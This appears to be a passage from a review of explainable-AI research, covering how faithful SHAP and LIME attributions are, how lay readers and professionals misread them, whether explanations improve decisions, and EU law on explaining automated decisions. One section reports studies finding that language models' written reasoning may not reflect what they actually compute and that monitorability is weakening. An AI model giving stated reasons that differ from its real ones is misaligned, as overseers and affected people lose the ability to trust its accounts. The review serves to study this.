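*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds a second condition, that the model must have been trained to handle the kinds of changes used in the test. Most deletion-based explanations of ordinary models fail it because those models were never trained on inputs with missing pieces. The condition is reasonable if the goal is to learn how the model treats normal inputs.

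### Alternatives to attribution

An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation, but calling a model interpretable doesn't prove that people can read its reasons correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers once treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on that. They want models described as inherently interpretable to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. A list of three rules passes easily because a reader can follow it to the decision, but a language model built to be interpretable needs much more evidence.

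Researchers can also study a model's internals by finding a pattern of activity, strengthening or weakening it, and checking whether the output changes. This tests the model's own workings instead of only its response to altered text, but it requires access that applicants and most auditors lack. Attribution can still be unreliable when the features are internal. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The correlation was about 0.26 to 0.28 for how much a feature mattered. For whether a feature pushed the output up or down, SHAP did no better than chance, while the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.41.

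A language model can also state its own reasons, which are far easier to read than a list of scores but may not be the real ones. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised this problem for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and there are signs that it is getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release for properties that help people oversee them, including whether the written reasoning is informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

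OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests why. Better base models can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning, and later training can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both studies are about catching harmful behaviour by AI agents, but a lender that copies a model's stated reasons into a refusal letter also depends on those reasons reflecting what the model computes.

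Attribution can help check that link. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the words that influence a model's decision with the words that influence its explanation of that decision, and notes that a model can give consistent explanations even when the two sets of words differ. If a refusal letter gives the applicant's debt as the reason, a simpler check is to replace the debt figure with an ordinary one and have the model reason again. If it still refuses, either the stated reason was false or something else in the file was enough for a refusal. In both cases, paying off the debt would not have got the applicant the loan.

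## Whether lay readers understand attribution scores and charts

Even a faithful explanation helps a refused applicant only if she reads it correctly. Suppose the lender sends her a chart of her SHAP scores: +10 for income, −17 for debt and +1 for years employed, with a starting value of 50 and a final score of 44. The table lists what she needs to know to read the chart and some mistakes she could easily make.

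| On the chart | What it means | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of 50 | The model's average score when past applicants' values replace all of hers | Taking it for the pass mark |
| Numbers such as −17 | Points on the lender's 100-point scale | Reading −17 as 17% of the decision |
| Plus or minus sign | Whether a feature moved her score up or down from the starting value | Thinking that more of a "plus" feature would help |
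| 50 + 10 − 17 + 1 = 44 | All the scores together account for her result | Removing one number and trusting the new total |

The starting value is confusing here because it happens to equal the pass mark. If past applicants had averaged 60, her scores would add up to −16, the gap between her and the average, but she would still need only 6 more points for a loan.

The units are even harder to understand when a model outputs a probability, because SHAP software often gives the scores in log-odds. A score of +1 then raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 95% probability only to 98%.

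The +10 invites the most tempting mistake. As the mirror-image models showed, it doesn't mean that a higher income would raise her score further.

### What people read into the scores

Most people can find the largest bar on a chart, but far fewer can say what its length means. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Participants read about fictional patients and saw each patient's cancer risk, estimated by the QCancer algorithm, with an explanation. Some explanations were SHAP charts, and others used Occlusion-1, a leave-one-out method that resets one feature at a time to a healthy person's value and reports how much the risk changes.

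When asked for the most important feature, 72% of the public and 86% of the students were right at least three times out of four. The researchers then offered four descriptions of what the percentages meant, one of them correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The paper reports odds, which convert to about 32% correct for SHAP among the public and 24% among the students, neither clearly different from guessing. For Occlusion-1, the figures were about 24% for the public and 39% for the students, and only the students did better than guessing.

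The wording may explain some of these failures. The correct description of a SHAP score began "A representative importance of this feature's value relative to the baseline value", which could make even someone who understands SHAP well hesitate. But the public did no better with Occlusion-1, which was described plainly.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Of their 200 participants in Britain, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. One was a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance to the model. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

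With the bar chart, 68% of participants correctly judged a statement about something it showed, such as whether glucose was the most important measurement. They also judged a statement about something it didn't show, such as whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed only how important each measurement was. The paper's regression implies that about 20% chose this answer, compared with the third expected from guessing. People who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

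People may avoid "cannot infer" because test questions usually have an answer. The kind of explanation also made a difference, since 39% correctly chose "cannot infer" for counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter the result. Counterfactuals were harder to read, though, and only 53% correctly judged what they stated. Xuan and colleagues used simple models with exact explanations, so inaccurate scores can't have caused the mistakes.

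SHAP scores can be positive or negative, which probably makes the same inference more tempting. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed SHAP charts of predicted Boston house prices to people with at least a bachelor's degree. They asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. Nobody can work this out from SHAP scores alone, but 91% answered that the price would rise or fall.

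Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants used common sense, since most people expect crime to lower house prices. Common sense may often give the right answer about the model, but a reader who relies on it won't notice when the model has learned something strange, such as the patient-ID pattern that Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to expose.

### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

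The same SHAP scores can appear in several kinds of chart. A bar chart has one bar per feature, with positive scores on one side of a line and negative scores on the other. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the starting value to the model's output. SHAP usually starts with the smallest score, so the applicant's plot would go from 50 to 51, then to 61 and finally to 44. A force plot puts all the scores in a single strip, where positive scores come from the left, negative scores come from the right, and the two meet at 44.

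Waterfall and force plots make it easier to see that the scores add up, but readers can mistake the 61 in a waterfall plot for the score the applicant would get with an ordinary level of debt. The model would give her 68.

Collaris and colleagues compared the three charts in two experiments with 546 people. Each person saw two of the charts, for two different houses with 12 features each, and answered nine questions about each chart. The table shows a typical participant's chance of answering correctly in the first experiment, calculated from the paper's regression.

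| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Whether a feature's effect is positive or negative | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What several features add up to | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The middle row is low partly because it includes the questions about increasing a feature. One question in the bottom row asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a given value, and many people overlooked the word "smallest".

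Among people seeing their first chart, the waterfall plot did no better than the bar chart, even on questions about adding up scores. The researchers had expected waterfall and force plots to help because both show how the scores combine. The waterfall plot had a slight advantage only as a second chart. The force plot did worst as a first chart, but that disadvantage largely disappeared for people who had already seen one of the other charts.

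The second experiment changed some of SHAP's odder design choices. The waterfall plot ran from top to bottom instead of bottom to top, and the force plot showed positive scores on the right. Neither change clearly improved people's answers. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts, which do as well as waterfall plots and are simpler.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found much less difference between SHAP's two plots. They analysed responses from 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, who saw a model that recommended whether to approve loans. In the first part, 438 participants each used one of six displays to answer questions about the same seven loan scenarios. A higher comprehension score means more correct answers.

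| Display | What it shows | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A bar for each feature and the probability of each outcome | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Scores joined end to end | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | Scores in a single strip | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of scores | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of how the output changes as one feature changes | 23.9 |
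| Anchors | If-then rules | 23.0 |

The force plot may have done better here because the model had five features instead of 12, and because participants had a tutorial and seven scenarios to get used to it. The questions were also different, so the studies don't directly contradict each other.

To isolate the effect of the design, Kaufman and colleagues used the same contribution values in every display of a scenario, so LIME's first place isn't evidence that its scores are easier to understand than SHAP's. Participants said that LIME's probability bars and table of features helped them, and a designer could add both to a SHAP chart. Several disliked SHAP's colours, which are red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, so the income that helped the applicant would be red on her chart.

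The low score for ceteris-paribus profiles should also be read with caution. The questions covered whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards "yes" or "no". None covered what would happen if a feature changed, which is what these profiles show and what a refused applicant usually wants to know. The profiles might well have scored highest on that question.

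Words can seem clearer than a chart even when the numbers are the same. In the cancer study, members of the public rated their understanding of Occlusion-1 at 6.55 out of 10 in sentences and 5.49 as a chart, compared with 5.62 for SHAP charts. The medical students rated the Occlusion-1 sentences and chart about equally. Rago and colleagues didn't test SHAP in sentences because they couldn't find a short wording that was both accurate and understandable. They also cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay readers preferred charts to text but often misread the charts.

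For one patient with a 31.9% risk of cancer, the sentences list difficulty swallowing as increasing the risk by 30.8%, age by 28.7% and indigestion by 22.1%, along with three smaller effects. The six numbers add up to 108%. Each is correct by itself, because resetting any one of the main features would remove much of the risk, but a patient who tried to add them would be confused. SHAP scores avoid this problem because they add up, but few people recognised what they mean.

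### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as bicycles, and lower their estimates when they have to explain how those things work. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP produces the same illusion.

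Their participants played private lenders on a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. The colour of each cell showed whether that detail of the request raised or lowered the estimate, and pointing at the cell displayed its SHAP score. They could load more requests or invent one to see what the model would predict. Forty people, mostly students, did this on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

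| When they rated their understanding | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without SHAP scores | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups ended up less sure of themselves than they had been after exploring the scores. The online group's final rating was also lower than its rating before seeing any SHAP scores.

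The last drop is weak evidence of an illusion, because almost anyone would feel less sure after a poor mark. The drop from 4.60 to 3.95 is more convincing because it came before any grading. Writing an explanation was enough to show many participants that they couldn't give a good one. The online group showed no such drop, perhaps because it put in less effort. Its members spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the scores, compared with 9.8 minutes in the other group.

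SHAP also caused only part of the overconfidence. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, and seeing the SHAP scores raised that rating by about 0.4.

Other studies also find a gap between how well people feel they understand explanations and how well they score on comprehension tests. In Kaufman and colleagues' loan study, the correlation between people's ratings of their own understanding and their scores was 0.33, so the ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. This fits Hase and Bansal's earlier finding that ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it helped. A lender that asks customers whether its explanations are clear will learn whether customers like the explanations, but not much about whether they read them correctly.

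### Predicting what the model will do

In simulatability tests, people predict the model's output, which is harder than reading numbers off a chart. Chromik and colleagues gave participants eight such questions. In six, participants read a loan request and chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in. In the other two, they chose which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The group with a researcher averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

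The participants had therefore learned something, but they still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Six of them thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help to explain the errors. They noticed that features interacted but often misjudged by how much. To remember what they had seen, they made up rules from a few striking cases and overlooked other features that had contributed. One such rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. Some assumed that the risk must rise or fall steadily with the number of dependents, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

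Chromik and colleagues didn't give the test to anyone who had seen only the predictions, so their study can't show how much of this learning came from SHAP. Hase and Bansal compared people's predictions before and after seeing explanations. They found that LIME improved predictions for tabular data, but found no clear evidence that it did so for text.

Results for images are mixed too. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 participants. People studied images with a classifier's answers and heatmaps of the pixels an attribution method rated as important, then tried to predict the classifier's answers on new images. Heatmaps helped when the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and when it sorted leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. They didn't help people predict the classifier's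 mistakes on photographs from ImageNet.

One likely reason is that heatmaps show only where the important pixels are, as with Rudin's maps for "husky" and "flute". The location is enough when the classifier relies on snow, because anyone can see the snow, but it doesn't show why a classifier mistakes one object for another.

These results suggest that attribution is most useful when the model follows a simple rule that the reader can recognise. The results can't be combined into a single figure for how much attribution helps, because the studies used different models, tasks and explanations.

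### When better understanding lowers trust

In Kaufman and colleagues' study, people who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), although companies often hope that explanations will increase trust. They probably trusted it less because it was unfair. In a test set, the model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

The statistics support this interpretation. On average, each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each extra point of comprehension. After controlling for perceived bias, comprehension had almost no effect on trust.

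Those figures are correlations, so Kaufman and colleagues also ran three experiments. They measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

- Adding each feature's contribution to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the model with a fairer one, while keeping the same display, lowered perceived bias by 0.33 and raised trust by 0.44.
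- Making the display for the unfair model more complicated lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by about 0.2, compared with a simplified display. Comprehension barely changed.

In the first two experiments, trust changed as it should have. The third result is more worrying because it means a lender could make an unfair model look fairer just by choosing a busier chart.

Participants may have reacted partly to seeing "sex" on the list of features. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory, including all 19 non-binary participants across the surveys, which used a data set that recorded only two sexes. People also trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan. The results therefore don't show that understanding a model generally lowers trust in it. Trust was also measured by questionnaire, which doesn't show whether explanations change people's decisions.

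### Readers with training

Knowing more about machine learning doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. When Collaris and colleagues combined their two experiments, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers. Skill with charts made no clear difference. However, these were self-reports from the general public, and few participants are likely to have built models professionally.

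In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who build models. Chromik and colleagues report that even data scientists and engineers took the charts produced by explanation tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgements instead of careful analysis.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Everyone had a tutorial and could write their own code. On ten multiple-choice questions afterwards, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question and could easily be chance in groups this small, but there is no sign that expertise helped. Both groups were very confident, at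 about 6 out of 7.

The novices made different mistakes. They examined every chart closely and treated SHAP as the truth about the data. One concluded from a chart that men had been more likely to survive, while another concluded that women had. Women were much more likely to survive, which a simple count in the data would have shown.

The experts were more sceptical, but often for the wrong reasons. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two clearly separated the three. Many were unsure what the numbers meant. One wondered whether a score of −0.86 was a slope, but a SHAP score doesn't give the change in the output for each unit of the feature. A refused applicant who assumes from such a score that more income would help makes a similar mistake. Experts who didn't trust SHAP could check the data with their own code, which few applicants can do.

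Misreadings also get into published research. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% drew conclusions about the data from scores that describe only the model, and that another 15% were ambiguous. A typical mistake was to read a positive score as proof that a feature increases sales or customer satisfaction in the real world. Top journals had published 76% of the papers that misread the scores and 73% of the whole sample, so their peer review doesn't seem to have filtered out the mistake.

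The papers came from a search and the classification relied on judging their wording, so 42% is a rough estimate of how common the mistake is. To show why the mistake matters, Ragodos and colleagues simulated loan applications, setting the true effect of every feature. They trained a neural network that was right 86% of the time, then used SHAP to explain why it approved an applicant they call John. SHAP ranked his record of late payments first, although credit score had the largest true effect. It also gave being married a negative score, although marriage slightly improved an applicant's chances.

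The ranking may accurately explain John's case. He had no late payments in two years, while the average applicant had 12. In a linear model, a SHAP score is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so a large gap can produce a large score. The ranking is wrong only if someone reads it as a list of what matters most to lenders. The negative score for marriage probably has another cause. John was married, so a model that had learned the small benefit of marriage should have given it a positive score. The network may have learned that effect wrongly, in which case the SHAP score correctly describes the network but not the real effect of marriage.

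Dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average brings the scores closer to the true effects, because it undoes the multiplication by that distance. Ragodos and colleagues found that this helps but doesn't solve the problem, since the model can still be wrong about the data. They advise researchers to use the scores only to suggest hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses by other means.

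## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Understanding an explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision. A loan officer who reads a SHAP chart perfectly can still approve the wrong loans, because the chart shows how the model arrived at a score of 44, while the officer has to decide whether the applicant would repay. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted a model's output from its explanations did not indicate whether those explanations helped them do a real task.

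### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

The lender wants appropriate reliance from its officer, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the model advises on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. The officer makes the final decision. He can only approve or refuse, so he is correct whenever he rejects wrong advice. The table shows how he might do with no explanation and with two kinds of explanation.

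| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 | 10 | 86 | 86 |
| Explanation that persuades | 79 | 13 | 92 | 86 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 79 | 7 | 86 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation leads the officer to accept three more correct recommendations and three more wrong ones, so his accuracy stays the same. A bank that measured only how often he agreed with the model would choose this explanation over the better one.

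Persuasion can still raise accuracy if the model is better than the person. An officer who gets 60 applications right by himself would get 80 right by copying the model every time, but he would then add nothing to the model's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. A fair test therefore has to compare advice given with an explanation to the same advice given without one.

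### A visible formula and a missed mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula, a linear regression on either two or eight features. The experiments test whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. They don't test LIME or SHAP, because the formula is an exact description of the model.

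People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Both groups would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

The formula also added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

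Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula did worse when they got no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when they got one.

### Highlights, charts and confidence scores

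Bansal and colleagues tested LIME on decisions where people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME rated most influential. No automatic method produced usable explanations for the law questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

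On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's confidence and 88% when LIME also highlighted the evidence for its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's case.

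On the book reviews, however, explaining the model's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the model's mistakes and so learned to rely on it less.

Accuracy also did not significantly improve when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, so the quality of the highlights doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

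In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people, few of whom knew much about loan approval, to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four other groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: a SHAP bar chart, similar past applications, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals showing what would have changed the result.

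Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but it had no statistically significant advantage. It may still have had an effect, since each group had only about 48 people and the estimate for SHAP was positive, with a p-value of 0.035. The researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came slightly closer to that threshold, at 0.015, although people found them harder to understand than the SHAP charts.

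The model's confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that a person would follow the advice were about 3.4 times as high when the model was confident. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors. The confident advice was right in two of four cases, and the unconfident advice in three of four. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, had adjusted their model's confidence scores to match how often it was right. A lender that shows its officers a confidence score needs to make the same adjustment.

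### Fraud analysts and doctors

Professionals might use explanations better than people recruited online, because they know more about the decision. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested this with three experienced fraud analysts, who reviewed online purchases using a model and explanations from methods including LIME and SHAP. It reported that the explanations improved the analysts' accuracy.

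Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, new purchases and a more realistic task. They found no evidence that the explanations helped the analysts more than the model's score alone. In the first study, half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in practice, and the analysts could only accept or reject each one. The new study let them refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. It also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, since missing a $1,000 fraud costs a shop far more than missing a $10 one.

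Three analysts are too few to show how the profession would respond, and so much changed at once that it is hard to tell which change mattered. But the same people using the same methods got a different result under more realistic conditions, which is a good reason to distrust the first result. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) also found no significant difference in performance between tasks with and without SHAP, although the participants' reasoning suggested that the scores influenced their decisions.

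Lundberg and colleagues reported a more encouraging result from medicine. Five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery better with a system that gave warnings and explained them using SHAP than without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that nobody tested the warnings without SHAP, so the improvement may have come entirely from the model. Bansal and colleagues list the doctors' scores as 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the system, and the model's score as 0.81 alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

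Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Seeing an AI's suggested dose shifted the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. When the suggestion came with a simple display of the most important features, the shift was 85. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the study measured how the explanation influenced prescriptions, not whether it improved treatment.

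*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found that clinicians generally rated SHAP as the most understandable and actionable of three methods. They agreed with the model's predictions 86% of the time on average, which may indicate over-reliance, according to the paper. The agreement rate alone can't show whether they relied on the model too much. In the loan officer's table, he agrees with the model 86 times both with no explanation and with the explanation that exposes errors.

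### What the studies show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

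Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The Vaccaro analysis compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments also differed in other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, isolates the effect of explanations better by comparing people who saw an AI's advice with people who saw the same kind of advice plus an explanation. Across 27 articles and 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations,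 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, that is about one extra correct decision in 110.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting:

| Studies included | Benefit of adding an explanation (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
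| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

Feature attributions had an average benefit of 0.11, but were not significantly better than counterfactuals or examples. The averages cover only decisions between fixed options, and explanations could still help a lot or do harm on individual tasks.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. They looked at whether participants were told the right answer after each decision, which people need to learn when an AI is reliable. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people using AI did worse, by 0.31, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When they got both explanations and feedback,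 they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate included zero.

Giving people feedback on their decisions is promising, but there is little evidence that it helps. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every review, and people shown LIME explanations still did no better than those shown only the confidence score. Lenders would also struggle to provide feedback, because a borrower may take years to default and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

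### Why the benefit is so small

People may treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to agree, without checking its content. The results for beer reviews and law questions are consistent with this. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment in which poor explanations swayed people as much as good ones. But at least some readers do check, since some doctors in their own study commented that the features in the explanations seemed physiologically implausible.

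If people miss a model's mistakes only because they don't check its advice, making them think before they see the advice should solve the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tried this in their third experiment by having people price all twelve apartments before seeing the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as those who didn't. But the experiment also had a shorter training phase and a different order of questions, so the early guesses may not fully explain this result.

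Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt a quick judgement, for example by requiring a decision before the advice appears or by showing an explanation only on request. Cau and Spano say these designs may improve accuracy and appropriate reliance. They also report that, in the 2021 study, the people who most enjoy thinking hard trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations. According to later studies, people who decide first and then revise may move closer to the AI's answer even when it is wrong.

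Effort may also be a cause. In the Bansal experiments, people took about 17 seconds to judge a beer or book review. To check LIME's highlights, they would have had to read the whole review, and then they would no longer have needed the highlights. Under time pressure, it makes sense to ignore such an explanation or to accept it without checking it. The apartment experiments are consistent with this. People who saw the eight-feature formula received the most information, but they made the worst price estimates of all the groups that had a model.

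If the effort account is right, explanations should help people more if they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano measured it with a six-question scale and found no difference in accuracy between people who scored high and low. They also report that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found no sign that the trait changed how explanations affected over-reliance when people solved difficult mazes with an AI. These results are weak evidence against the effort account, because someone who enjoys puzzles may still not want to study loan applications for a small payment.

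An attribution doesn't show whether the advice is right, and better habits can't change that. SHAP scores add up to the model's output whether or not the output is correct. The refused applicant's −17 for debt would be the same even if she were certain to repay. The officer can find a mistake only by using something he knows himself, for example that she has already paid off the debt in the file.

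The fourth apartment experiment supports this. The warning about the unusual layout helped people correct the model, but those who also saw the formula did no better than those who didn't, even though the formula showed the $350,000 per bathroom. Bansal and colleagues got a similar result when they highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People became less willing to follow the low-confidence advice, but they didn't make more correct decisions overall.

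Hullman and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, argue that many studies don't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. If so, failure in those studies is weak evidence of how carefully people read.

A warning that an application is unusual may therefore help the lender's officers more than another chart. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, and hiding the first model's details until the user asks for them.

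### Where explanations are more useful

An explanation is more likely to help when checking it is much easier than finding the answer. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but anyone can quickly see whether a suggested route crosses a wall. Similarly, if a lending model misread one phrase in a long file, such as "no defaults since 2019", an attribution that points to the phrase lets the loan officer check it in seconds. The attribution would help little if the model read the file correctly but its forecast was doubtful, because the officer can't look up in the file whether the applicant will repay.

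Explanations are also better suited to debugging, because a developer doesn't have to decide whether any one prediction is right. The developer only has to notice that the model relies on something that shouldn't matter, as when LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this themselves when they saw from their model's formula that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices, and they used that to design the apartments that participants misjudged. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

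The same reasoning applies to choosing between two equally accurate models when attributions show that one relies on something like patient ID numbers. The evidence for both uses comes more from worked examples than from controlled experiments, and both still depend on the developer questioning the chart, which the data scientists in earlier studies often failed to do.

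## Explanations written for the people a decision affects

An applicant who is refused a loan needs different things from an explanation than a loan officer does. She wants to know why the lender refused her, whether it got anything wrong and what she could change. The law often entitles her to some of this information, so the legal rules are a useful standard for judging whether LIME or SHAP output is good enough to send her.

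### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received also showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the result the agency had given the operator.

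An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should get the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. To let her check them, he also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year. But the Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and can contest the decision.

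The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard. CK had already received a simple, readable account, but its main fault was that it didn't match the real assessment. The Court said the agency must explain the difference between the two.

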